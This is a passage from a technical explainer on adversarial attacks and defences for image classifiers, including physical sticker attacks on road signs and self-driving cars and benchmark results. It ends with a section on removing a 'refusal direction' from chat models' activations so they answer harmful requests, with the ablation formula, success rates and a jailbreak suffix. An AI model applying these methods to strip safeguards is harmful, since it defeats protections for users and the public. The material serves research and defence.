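A service that returns only a label gives an attacker far less information. Most small changes to an image leave the label as it was, so the attacker can't tell which of them helped. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting with a large change that already produces a wrong label, then shrinking it while checking that the label stays wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the method and applied it to two Clarifai models. Such searches can take thousands of queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced a more efficient label-only method and compared it with the Boundary Attack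 at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

Papernot and colleagues pointed out that paid services may set quotas and that heavy querying makes an attacker easier to detect. Training a substitute model also takes thousands of queries, but the attacker makes them only once and can then attack any number of images.

### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation needs no queries when the attacker uses it, nor any new calculation for each image. It is a single δ, within the budget, for which

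k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) for most images x

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of pictures in turn. Whenever the current δ failed to change a picture's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, added it to δ, and projected the sum back into the budget.

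They computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness steps, and tested them on the 50,000 validation pictures. Across six networks, the perturbation changed the label of 78 to 94 per cent of these unseen pictures. A perturbation computed from only 500 training pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed GoogLeNet's label for more than 30 per cent of the validation pictures.

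A perturbation computed for one network also changed between 39 and 74 per cent of the labels another network gave. Retraining a network on images with universal perturbations helped only a little. After five extra passes through such images, a new perturbation still changed 76.2 per cent of its labels, down from 93.7 per cent.

### Surviving the camera

All these attacks send the altered numbers straight to the classifier. A printed image has to pass through a printer, the light in the room and a lens, and the camera may see it tilted or from far away. Perturbations made with standard methods often stop working after such changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore included the changes in the optimisation. In their method, expectation over transformation, the attacker looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

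E_t [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise, and E_t is the average over many of them. The first term rewards confidence in the target class, and the second penalises visible differences d between the transformed images. At each step the attacker samples new transformations and follows the average gradient. For a solid object, t includes rendering the object's surface pattern from a random viewpoint. Each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of values in the pattern, so the gradient can pass through the rendering too.

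The team used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that Inception v3 would label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, chose another wrong label 16 times and recognised the turtle twice. It labelled a baseball made the same way "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Fooling the classifier from a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger and more visible change.

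The adversarial patch abandons the attempt to hide. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker p to maximise

E_{x, t, l} [ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A places the sticker on picture x at location l after transformation t. Because the average also runs over pictures and locations, the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. In the main demonstration, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana", with 97 per cent confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the answer was "toaster", with 99 per cent confidence.

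Brown and colleagues also inserted patches digitally at random places in ImageNet pictures, using 400 pictures for each patch size. The patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, and a patch trained on four networks could fool a fifth network. A printed patch was less effective in a physical test without access to the weights. It had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

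### Road signs in the laboratory and from a moving car

Road signs became the standard test for physical attacks because misreading one could cause a crash. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a classifier that its authors had trained on 17 kinds of American sign. They optimised the perturbation over real photographs taken at different distances and angles, and over synthetically altered images. They confined it to a few black and white stickers and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

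In the laboratory, they photographed a stop sign bearing the stickers from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph, though sometimes by a narrow margin, such as 37 per cent confidence against 31 per cent for "stop". In the field test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a smartphone mounted on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The attack produced the chosen label in 84.8 per cent of these frames.

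Even the field test fell far short of an attack on a self-driving car. The team had the classifier's weights, the track was straight, and someone cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser, partly random cropping, the rate at which the classifier gave the chosen wrong label fell to 70 per cent, although it gave some wrong label 90 per cent of the time. A car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene first. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test by Lu and colleagues in which these attacks didn't fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to attack one.

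Bright daylight can also weaken an attack. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), researchers painted signs with fluorescent ink, lit them with an ultraviolet lamp, and recorded them with a dashcam in a Tesla. The ink hid the sign from the detector YOLOv3 in 91.59 per cent of frames in dim light (200 lux), but in 31.48 per cent at 3,000 lux. A sunny afternoon can be about ten times brighter still. Academic models on a separate computer processed the video, so the test didn't involve Tesla's own software.

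Newer sticker attacks often have similar limits. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses stickers that don't have to be designed for each sign, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places the perturbation along the sign's edge. But the physical test in *The Outline of Deception* used photographs of A4 printouts, which were much smaller than real signs, and tested them on research classifiers.

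### What happened with production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from detecting a sign, on four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They didn't have the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. The attacks never succeeded in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer in the original papers.

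The two exceptions each made the same car model miss a stop sign in all three runs, and one of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The low average therefore understates the risk for that model. The cars were driven at only 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park, and three runs are too few to distinguish an attack that always fails from one that works one time in ten.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack hides it 90 per cent of the time at each, the probability of hiding it for the whole approach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. When the researchers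 scored earlier attacks in this stricter way, some success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even for white-box attacks.

But memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Many attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly from public detectors to the cars' own software.

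A car's memory of detected signs helps an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there. One mistaken detection is enough, so an attack that works only 10 per cent of the time at each of ten independent moments has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports such an attack on commercial systems from two leading brands. The researchers drove past their fake signs ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, and cleared the car's memory between runs. The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of runs overall. A run counted as a success if a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display, and the car did not have to brake.

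## How well do defended image classifiers hold up?

Adversarial training, which means attacking a classifier throughout its training, is the most reliable known way to make it resist small perturbations. It has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 74 per cent. Many alternatives looked just as good when published but failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

### Adversarial training

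Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the usual search for good weights.

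For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact answer. Take the cat-and-dog classifier from earlier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and a picture whose score is 0.5 on the correct side. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, or 0.96, so adversarial training treats the picture as if it had a score of

0.5 − 0.96 = −0.46

An image counts as a mistake when its score is less than ε‖w‖₁, even if the classifier gets the unaltered image right. To correct the mistake, training has to raise the score by more than it raises ε‖w‖₁. It can do so by relying on pixels that predict the class strongly and dropping the many weights that each help only a little.

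A neural network has no such formula, so training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed pictures, and updates the weights once. It then discards the perturbed pictures, because the new weights are vulnerable to different perturbations. The update can hold δ fixed because of a theorem that the slope of a maximum equals the slope at the point that attains it.

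PGD may miss the worst perturbation, however. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final perturbations lay far apart, nearly at right angles to one another, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a much worse perturbation is unlikely, though still possible. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46 per cent under the strongest attack they tried. AutoAttack has since lowered the figure for their public model to 44.04 per cent, one of the smallest drops among defences of that period.

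Mądry and colleagues also found that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered pictures accurately. A robust decision boundary has to go around the whole box of allowed perturbations around each training picture, rather than just pass between the pictures themselves.

The method requires a lot of computation because each PGD step takes about as much as an ordinary training step. With ten PGD steps per picture, an update takes about eleven times the usual computation. A single FGSM step would only double it, and several groups have looked for similar savings. RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 41.47 and 43.21 per cent for two methods built for speed, close to the 44.04 per cent of Mądry and colleagues. The current leading models use far more computation. The top CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the dataset's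 own 50,000 training pictures.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, reduced the attacker's gradient to zero but left the network as vulnerable as before. Later defences masked the gradient in other ways. Some rounded the pixel values or passed the picture through another step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Others resized or altered each picture at random, so a gradient computed on one run was wrong for the next. Others sent the picture through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient vanish or explode.

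None of this removes the adversarial examples, and an attacker can recover a usable direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They attacked defences that use a step function by running the real network forwards, then replacing the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence rounds 0.47 to 0.5, the true slope there is zero, but the output follows the input closely over larger distances, so a slope of one is a much better guide. They attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many runs, as in the attack that produced the 3D-printed turtle.

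Talluri recounts that they used these techniques to break seven of the nine defences they examined from the ICLR 2018 conference, six completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined from leading conferences. Most of the inventors of these defences knew about gradient masking and had tried to design attacks against their own work. Neither sample was random, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs partly for teaching, so the counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They do show that peer review and inventors' own attacks missed many flawed defences.

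There are similar failures at the lower end of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where four defended models classify around 90 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly but have a robust accuracy between 0 and 1.35 per cent. Just above them is the model whose robust accuracy AutoAttack cut from a claimed 52.4 per cent to 18.50 per cent. Each of its layers keeps only the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, which makes the output jump in a way the gradient doesn't capture. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, helped to lower the model's robust accuracy to 7.40 per cent. RobustBench also lists an attack tailored to the same defence that reduced another model's robust accuracy to 0.16 per cent.

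Diffusion purification is a more recent defense that failed. The defender adds noise to the incoming picture, has an image generator remove the noise, and classifies the result, hoping to remove the perturbation too. The generator works in many steps and draws random numbers at each run, which makes the gradient hard to compute and different every time. Early evaluations used approximate gradients and often a single random draw. Talluri reports that when Kassis and colleagues (2025) computed the gradient correctly and sampled the randomness properly, the robustness collapsed, even in versions that take a majority vote over several runs. A separate group confirmed the result.

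Adversarial training can mask gradients too. Talluri cites 2025 work on TRADES, a popular variant that balances ordinary and robust accuracy. In that work, certain choices of batch size, learning rate and the weighting between the two accuracies masked gradients and inflated robustness scores. Adversarially trained models therefore still need to be tested with strong attacks.

*RobustBench* deals with the problem partly by accepting only models whose gradients are generally non-zero, that involve no randomness, and that run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often hamper gradient attacks without becoming much more robust. The rules would exclude diffusion purification. They also exclude randomised smoothing, although Croce and colleagues explicitly exempt it from their argument because it comes with a proof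 of robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that a picture is safe within stated limits, which a failed attack cannot do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the best-known one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is drawn independently for each pixel value.

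Let p be the probability that f gives the winning class A to a noisy copy of x. An attacker now shifts x by some δ of ℓ2 length r, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. How many votes can A lose? The answer depends on where in the cloud f answers "A". The arrangement that costs A the most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side that the cloud is leaving. Only the direction of δ then matters, and the calculation has one dimension. Before the attack, the centre of the cloud lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations inside the boundary, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the standard bell curve. The attack uses up r/σ of them. Whatever f looks like, therefore,

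probability of A after the attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half, so that A still wins, as long as r is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. A more general version also uses an upper limit p_B on the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). If we know only that the runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p, we set p_B = 1 − p and the two formulas agree.

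For example, let σ be 0.25 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let f answer "cat" for 99 per cent of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 can change the smoothed classifier's answer. RobustBench's limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and at that length "cat" would still get at least 63 per cent of the votes.

The same radius covers much less of an ℓ∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, three times the certified radius of 0.58. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount, that radius allows fewer than three brightness steps per value for a CIFAR-10 picture and less than half a step for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

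Doubling the noise σ to 0.5 would double the radius R if p stayed at 0.99, but the extra noise makes the picture harder for f to recognise. If p falls to 0.90, R is 0.64, barely more than before. The defender must also estimate p by sampling. Even if f gives the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies, the defender can only conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that p is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.25, this limits R to about 0.95, and the estimate takes 100,000 runs of the network for a single picture.

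If the mathematics and the software are correct, a certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so no later re-evaluation can lower it. But it guarantees only that the answer is stable, and the smoothed classifier can misclassify a picture with a large certified radius. An attacker who exceeds the radius may even be able to produce such a picture, so a certificate can't be used to detect attacks. It also doesn't cover stickers, rotations or a shift by one pixel, because these can have a large ℓ2 length. With sampling, there is also a small chance, 0.1 per cent in the example, that the estimate of p was too high and the radius is invalid.

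Other methods certify a network without adding noise, by calculating limits on what each layer can output. RobustBench includes one such model, from 2020, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 32.64 per cent. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the two figures, so it is known to within half a percentage point, more precisely than for any of the leading models. However, the model classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. Such proofs also depend on the software that checks them, and Talluri mentions a test suite, SoundnessBench, that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

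### The best results on RobustBench

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 is 73.71 per cent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model, from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. An attacker can therefore make this model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench is 84.97 per cent. On ImageNet, the best result is 59.68 per cent with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, from a model that classifies 78.62 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, so the two ℓ∞ results don't show how much harder the larger pictures are to defend.

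Bunzel and RobustBench rank CIFAR-10 models differently because they use different measures of accuracy under attack. The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure and ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28 per cent, while RobustBench uses the lowest figure and ranks it second, with 73.10 per cent.

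MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after adversarial training. It replaces activations close to their average with that average. The aim is to erase small variations that matter little for recognising the picture but that adversarial perturbations exploit. This also removes the gradient in that range. If the average is 2.0, and the operator turns both 2.1 and 2.2 into 2.0, the gradient between them is zero. The attack that lowered the score combined AutoAttack's APGD with the smooth replacement for step functions that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced six years earlier.

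| Test (ℓ∞ budget) | Network without the operator | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), an earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all four cases, the operator appears to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the whole gain disappears under the stronger attack, and the modified networks end up slightly less robust than the originals. RobustBench shows the same reversal for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10, so a single unlucky test can't explain it. The correction is small compared with the drop for defences whose accuracy under attack fell to zero, because the underlying adversarial training still works. But it is large enough to change which model ranks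 first, and the affected model met the leaderboard's entry rules.

A cleverer attack might also lower the other leaders' figures. The best entries currently score 59.53 per cent for 2019, 65.87 for 2020, 71.07 for 2023 and 73.71 for 2024. There are no later entries. Research has continued, so the gap may only mean that fewer groups submit their models, and a higher result may exist elsewhere.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

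Papers on robust classifiers usually report accuracy on unaltered pictures, but seldom report how accurate the classifier could have been without the defence. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 models in *VanillaBench*. He measured the gap in accuracy between each model and two "vanilla" models, which have had only ordinary training: the best one on the same pictures and one with the same architecture.

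| Test and budget | Mean ordinary accuracy of robust models | Points behind the best vanilla model | Points behind the same architecture (number of models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 (30) |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much the defence reduces accuracy. The best vanilla models may be larger, better designed, or trained on huge private photo collections, which are advantages unrelated to robustness. For about half of the 186 models tested on small pictures, Bunzel found no published vanilla accuracy for the same architecture and had to use a related architecture instead, so the table leaves these comparisons out.

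The averages also include old models. On ImageNet, the mean ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56 per cent for models published in 2019 to 77.35 per cent for those published in 2024. The best vanilla model improved less over the same years, from 87.54 to 91.00 per cent, so the gap narrowed from about 25 points to 14.

RobustBench has results for both ordinary and robust versions of WideResNet-28-10, a widely used CIFAR-10 architecture. With ordinary training, it classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack. A robust version from 2019 reached 89.69 per cent on unaltered pictures and 59.53 under attack, and one from 2023 reached 92.44 and 67.31. The 2023 version is still 2.3 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinarily trained one, which means it makes 45 per cent more mistakes on them. This gap probably understates the accuracy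 lost to robust training, because the 2023 version was trained with 20 million synthetic images and the ordinarily trained one was not.

Some designers combine a robust classifier with a standard one, accepting less robustness to reduce ordinary errors. The best of these hybrids on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 69.71 per cent under attack. That is 1.5 points higher than the overall leader on unaltered pictures and 4 points lower under attack. MixedNUTS therefore makes fewer total errors if the attacker targets less than about 27 per cent of the pictures.

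### Training against one norm and facing another

All these figures assume that the attacker keeps to the norm and budget that the defender trained for. A linear classifier shows why that matters. Let classifier A have 3,072 weights of size 0.01, as before, and let classifier B have ten weights of size 0.5 and ignore every other pixel value. Both give some picture a score of 0.5. The most that an attacker can take off the score is ε‖w‖₁ with an ℓ∞ budget and ε‖w‖₂ with an ℓ2 budget:

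| | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, 3,072 small weights | 0.96, so the label flips | 0.28, so the label holds |
| Classifier B, ten large weights | 0.16, so the label holds | 0.79, so the label flips |

Each classifier withstands attacks within one of RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 budgets but not the other. Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes a linear classifier towards B. But B depends on so few input values that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can concentrate the whole change on them. In neural networks, though, robustness in one norm often partly carries over to another.

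Rankings of real networks can also change with the type of perturbation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Both designs had a first stage of small convolutions, which improved robustness. ConvNeXt did best against ℓ∞ attacks, the type used in training. For the medium-sized models, RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 56.14 per cent and the transformer's as 54.66. The transformer did best against types of perturbation not used in training.

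Averaging robustness over several norms can hide a serious weakness. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models, though he is a single researcher testing his own software. He also describes a larger study, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When they scored each model by the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. The strongest attacks probably contribute a lot to that result, since they go far beyond what anyone had trained for.

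Adversarial training usually helps classifiers recognise pictures with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, but it can hurt them when the picture has heavy artificial fog. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 pictures. A model without adversarial training got 74.4 per cent right, while three models with ℓ∞ adversarial training got between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent. Across a wider range of corruptions, one large network scored 82.82 per cent after ℓ∞ training and 88.23 per cent after ℓ2 training, so the choice of norm also mattered. A smaller network without adversarial training scored 73.46 per cent.

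## How does steering stop a language model from refusing?

A chat model's average activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers. Researchers can compute this difference as a single direction, and removing that direction from the activations makes many open models answer harmful requests. Researchers have since found that refusal also depends on other directions and, in models that write out their reasoning before answering, on the text of that reasoning.

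### Building a steering vector

Most steering vectors come from contrastive prompts, which differ in the property of interest and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Turner and colleagues used a single pair, "Love" and "Hate". But two words also differ in spelling, in how common they are and in the phrases they appear in, and all of this ends up in the vector. The difference in means reduces the problem by using many prompts of each kind:

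d = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation, at one layer and token position, over prompts with the property, and ν is the average over prompts without it. Averaging tends to cancel out the peculiarities of single prompts. If these are independent, averaging over 100 prompts shrinks them to a tenth of their size, while the difference between the two groups stays the same. Any other difference between the groups also remains. For example, if the harmful prompts were all longer than the harmless ones, d would partly measure length.

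The length of d is the distance between the two averages. Since ν + d = μ, adding d once moves a typical activation from the second group to where a typical activation from the first group lies.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone sorting the prompts first. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum,

h ≈ c + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

where c is a constant vector, the u's are learned directions, and the a's say how strongly each direction is present. Training pushes nearly all the a's to zero for any given token, so each activation has to be explained by a few directions. Researchers then read the texts for which, say, a₂ is large and give u₂ a label. The label is a guess until they steer with u₂ and see what the model does.

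A third method uses gradients to search for the vector, much as an attacker searches for an image perturbation. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted a direction until it met three aims. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. The difference-in-means method does not include the third aim or otherwise account for side effects.

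### How reliably steering works

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found substantial limits even on prompts like those used to build the vector. For some concepts, spurious biases explained much of the variation in how well steering worked across inputs. For instance, a model that already favours the first of two options might look well steered when the desired option comes first. The vectors often worked on new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes in wording.

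Two properties of the training activations help predict such failures, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The first is how closely the differences between paired activations point in the same direction. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the steering vector matches neither pair closely. The second property is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate. Both properties only correlate with success, so they can help a researcher spot a poor vector but don't show how to fix it.

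The effect of steering on refusals also depends on the form of the test. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a vector built from multiple-choice questions changed refusals in multiple-choice tests but not in longer replies.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) describes a further weakness of adding a fixed vector. The same steering strength can produce different behaviour on different prompts, because the fixed vector doesn't adjust for how much of the steered property is already there. For example, a model might refuse when its activation along some direction reaches 6. If two prompts start at 1 and 5, adding 3 takes them to 4 and 8, so the model answers the first and refuses the second.

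### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means to refusal in 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave a candidate direction. The researchers chose one per model by testing, on separate prompts, how well it switched refusal off and on and how little else it changed.

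To take the direction out, they used directional ablation. Let r be d scaled to length one. Then

h′ = h − (r · h) r

The product r · h measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For example, let r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (10, −5). Then

r · h = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = 2

h′ = (10, −5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8.8, −6.6)

The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 8.8 − 0.8 × 6.6 = 0, and its length is nearly unchanged, at 11 compared with 11.18. Ablation changes each activation by whatever amount brings its component along r to zero, so an activation with a component of −2 would have 2r added to it. In a model whose residual stream has 5,120 entries, ablation removes one dimension and leaves the other 5,119 unchanged, which helps explain why the rest of the model's behaviour can survive.

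Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common. Adding d at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, the steered Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

A second test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation.

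| Model | Attack success with no attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt, unlike Qwen's, has an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that ablation disables trained refusal but leaves the model able to follow instructions, including an instruction not to cause harm. If so, the direction they removed isn't the only thing that can make a model refuse.

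Other abilities changed little. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are similar to topics the models learned to refuse.

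Part of that loss occurs because the direction is only roughly estimated. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing their optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40 per cent less, on average, than removing the difference in means. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, scored 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 with the difference in means removed, and 56.7 with the optimised direction removed.

Text alone can also suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues appended a computed string of characters to harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. The string made the model comply and lowered the activations' similarity with the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions. A random string of the same length had neither effect. The eight attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the instruction,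 but they drew on the computed string when it was present. The experiment tested only one string on one small model, so it doesn't show how jailbreaks work in general.

Results on more recent models are much less uniform. *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ablation on 15 models. On HarmBench, it succeeded for 96.22 per cent of requests with Ministral3-14B and 87.42 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B, but only 35.84 per cent with Olmo3-7B, 3.31 per cent with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.60 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The average was about 47 per cent. Age doesn't explain the spread, since the rate for the older Llama-2 7B was only 1.80 per cent. Arditi and colleagues had measured 22.6 or 79.9 per cent for that model, depending on the system prompt, so the result depends on the set-up as much as on the model.

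### The same step as DeepFool

Piras and colleagues noticed that ablation is an old attack in a new place. Train a linear probe to predict from an activation whether the model will refuse:

φ(h) = w · h + b

A positive score predicts refusal and a negative score predicts an answer. If w has length one, DeepFool's step to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is

h′ = h − φ(h) w

When w = r and b = 0, this becomes h − (r · h) r, which is directional ablation. In the example above, the probe's score is 2, so the activation moves a distance of 2 and lands on the boundary at (8.8, −6.6).

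On this view, ablation is the weakest attack that could work. It moves activations only as far as the boundary, where the probe predicts neither outcome, whereas DeepFool in practice goes slightly past it. Piras and colleagues also describe a stronger attack that pushes activations past the boundary. It succeeded more often than ablation on all 15 models.

The parallel with images is only partial. DeepFool attacks the classifier whose label the attacker wants to change. In steering, the probe only stands in for the model's real decision, which depends on all the later layers and the words the model goes on to write. Ablation also uses the same r at every layer, although the direction that separates the two groups of activations may be different at other layers.

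### Does the boundary separate refusals from answers?

The algebra is exact, but the explanation built on it needs one more condition. With b = 0, the boundary passes through the origin, where every activation is zero. It separates refused from answered prompts only if the first have positive components along r and the second have negative ones. The difference in means guarantees something weaker. Because r is d divided by its length,

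r · μ − r · ν = ‖μ − ν‖

so, at the layer that supplied r, the harmful average lies farther along r than the harmless one. Both averages could still lie on the same side of zero. Adding one constant vector to every activation would leave r unchanged and move both averages by the same amount. Three invented cases with the same gap of 5 show what is at stake:

| Average component along r, harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Midpoint | What ablation does to a typical harmful prompt |
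|---|---|---|---|
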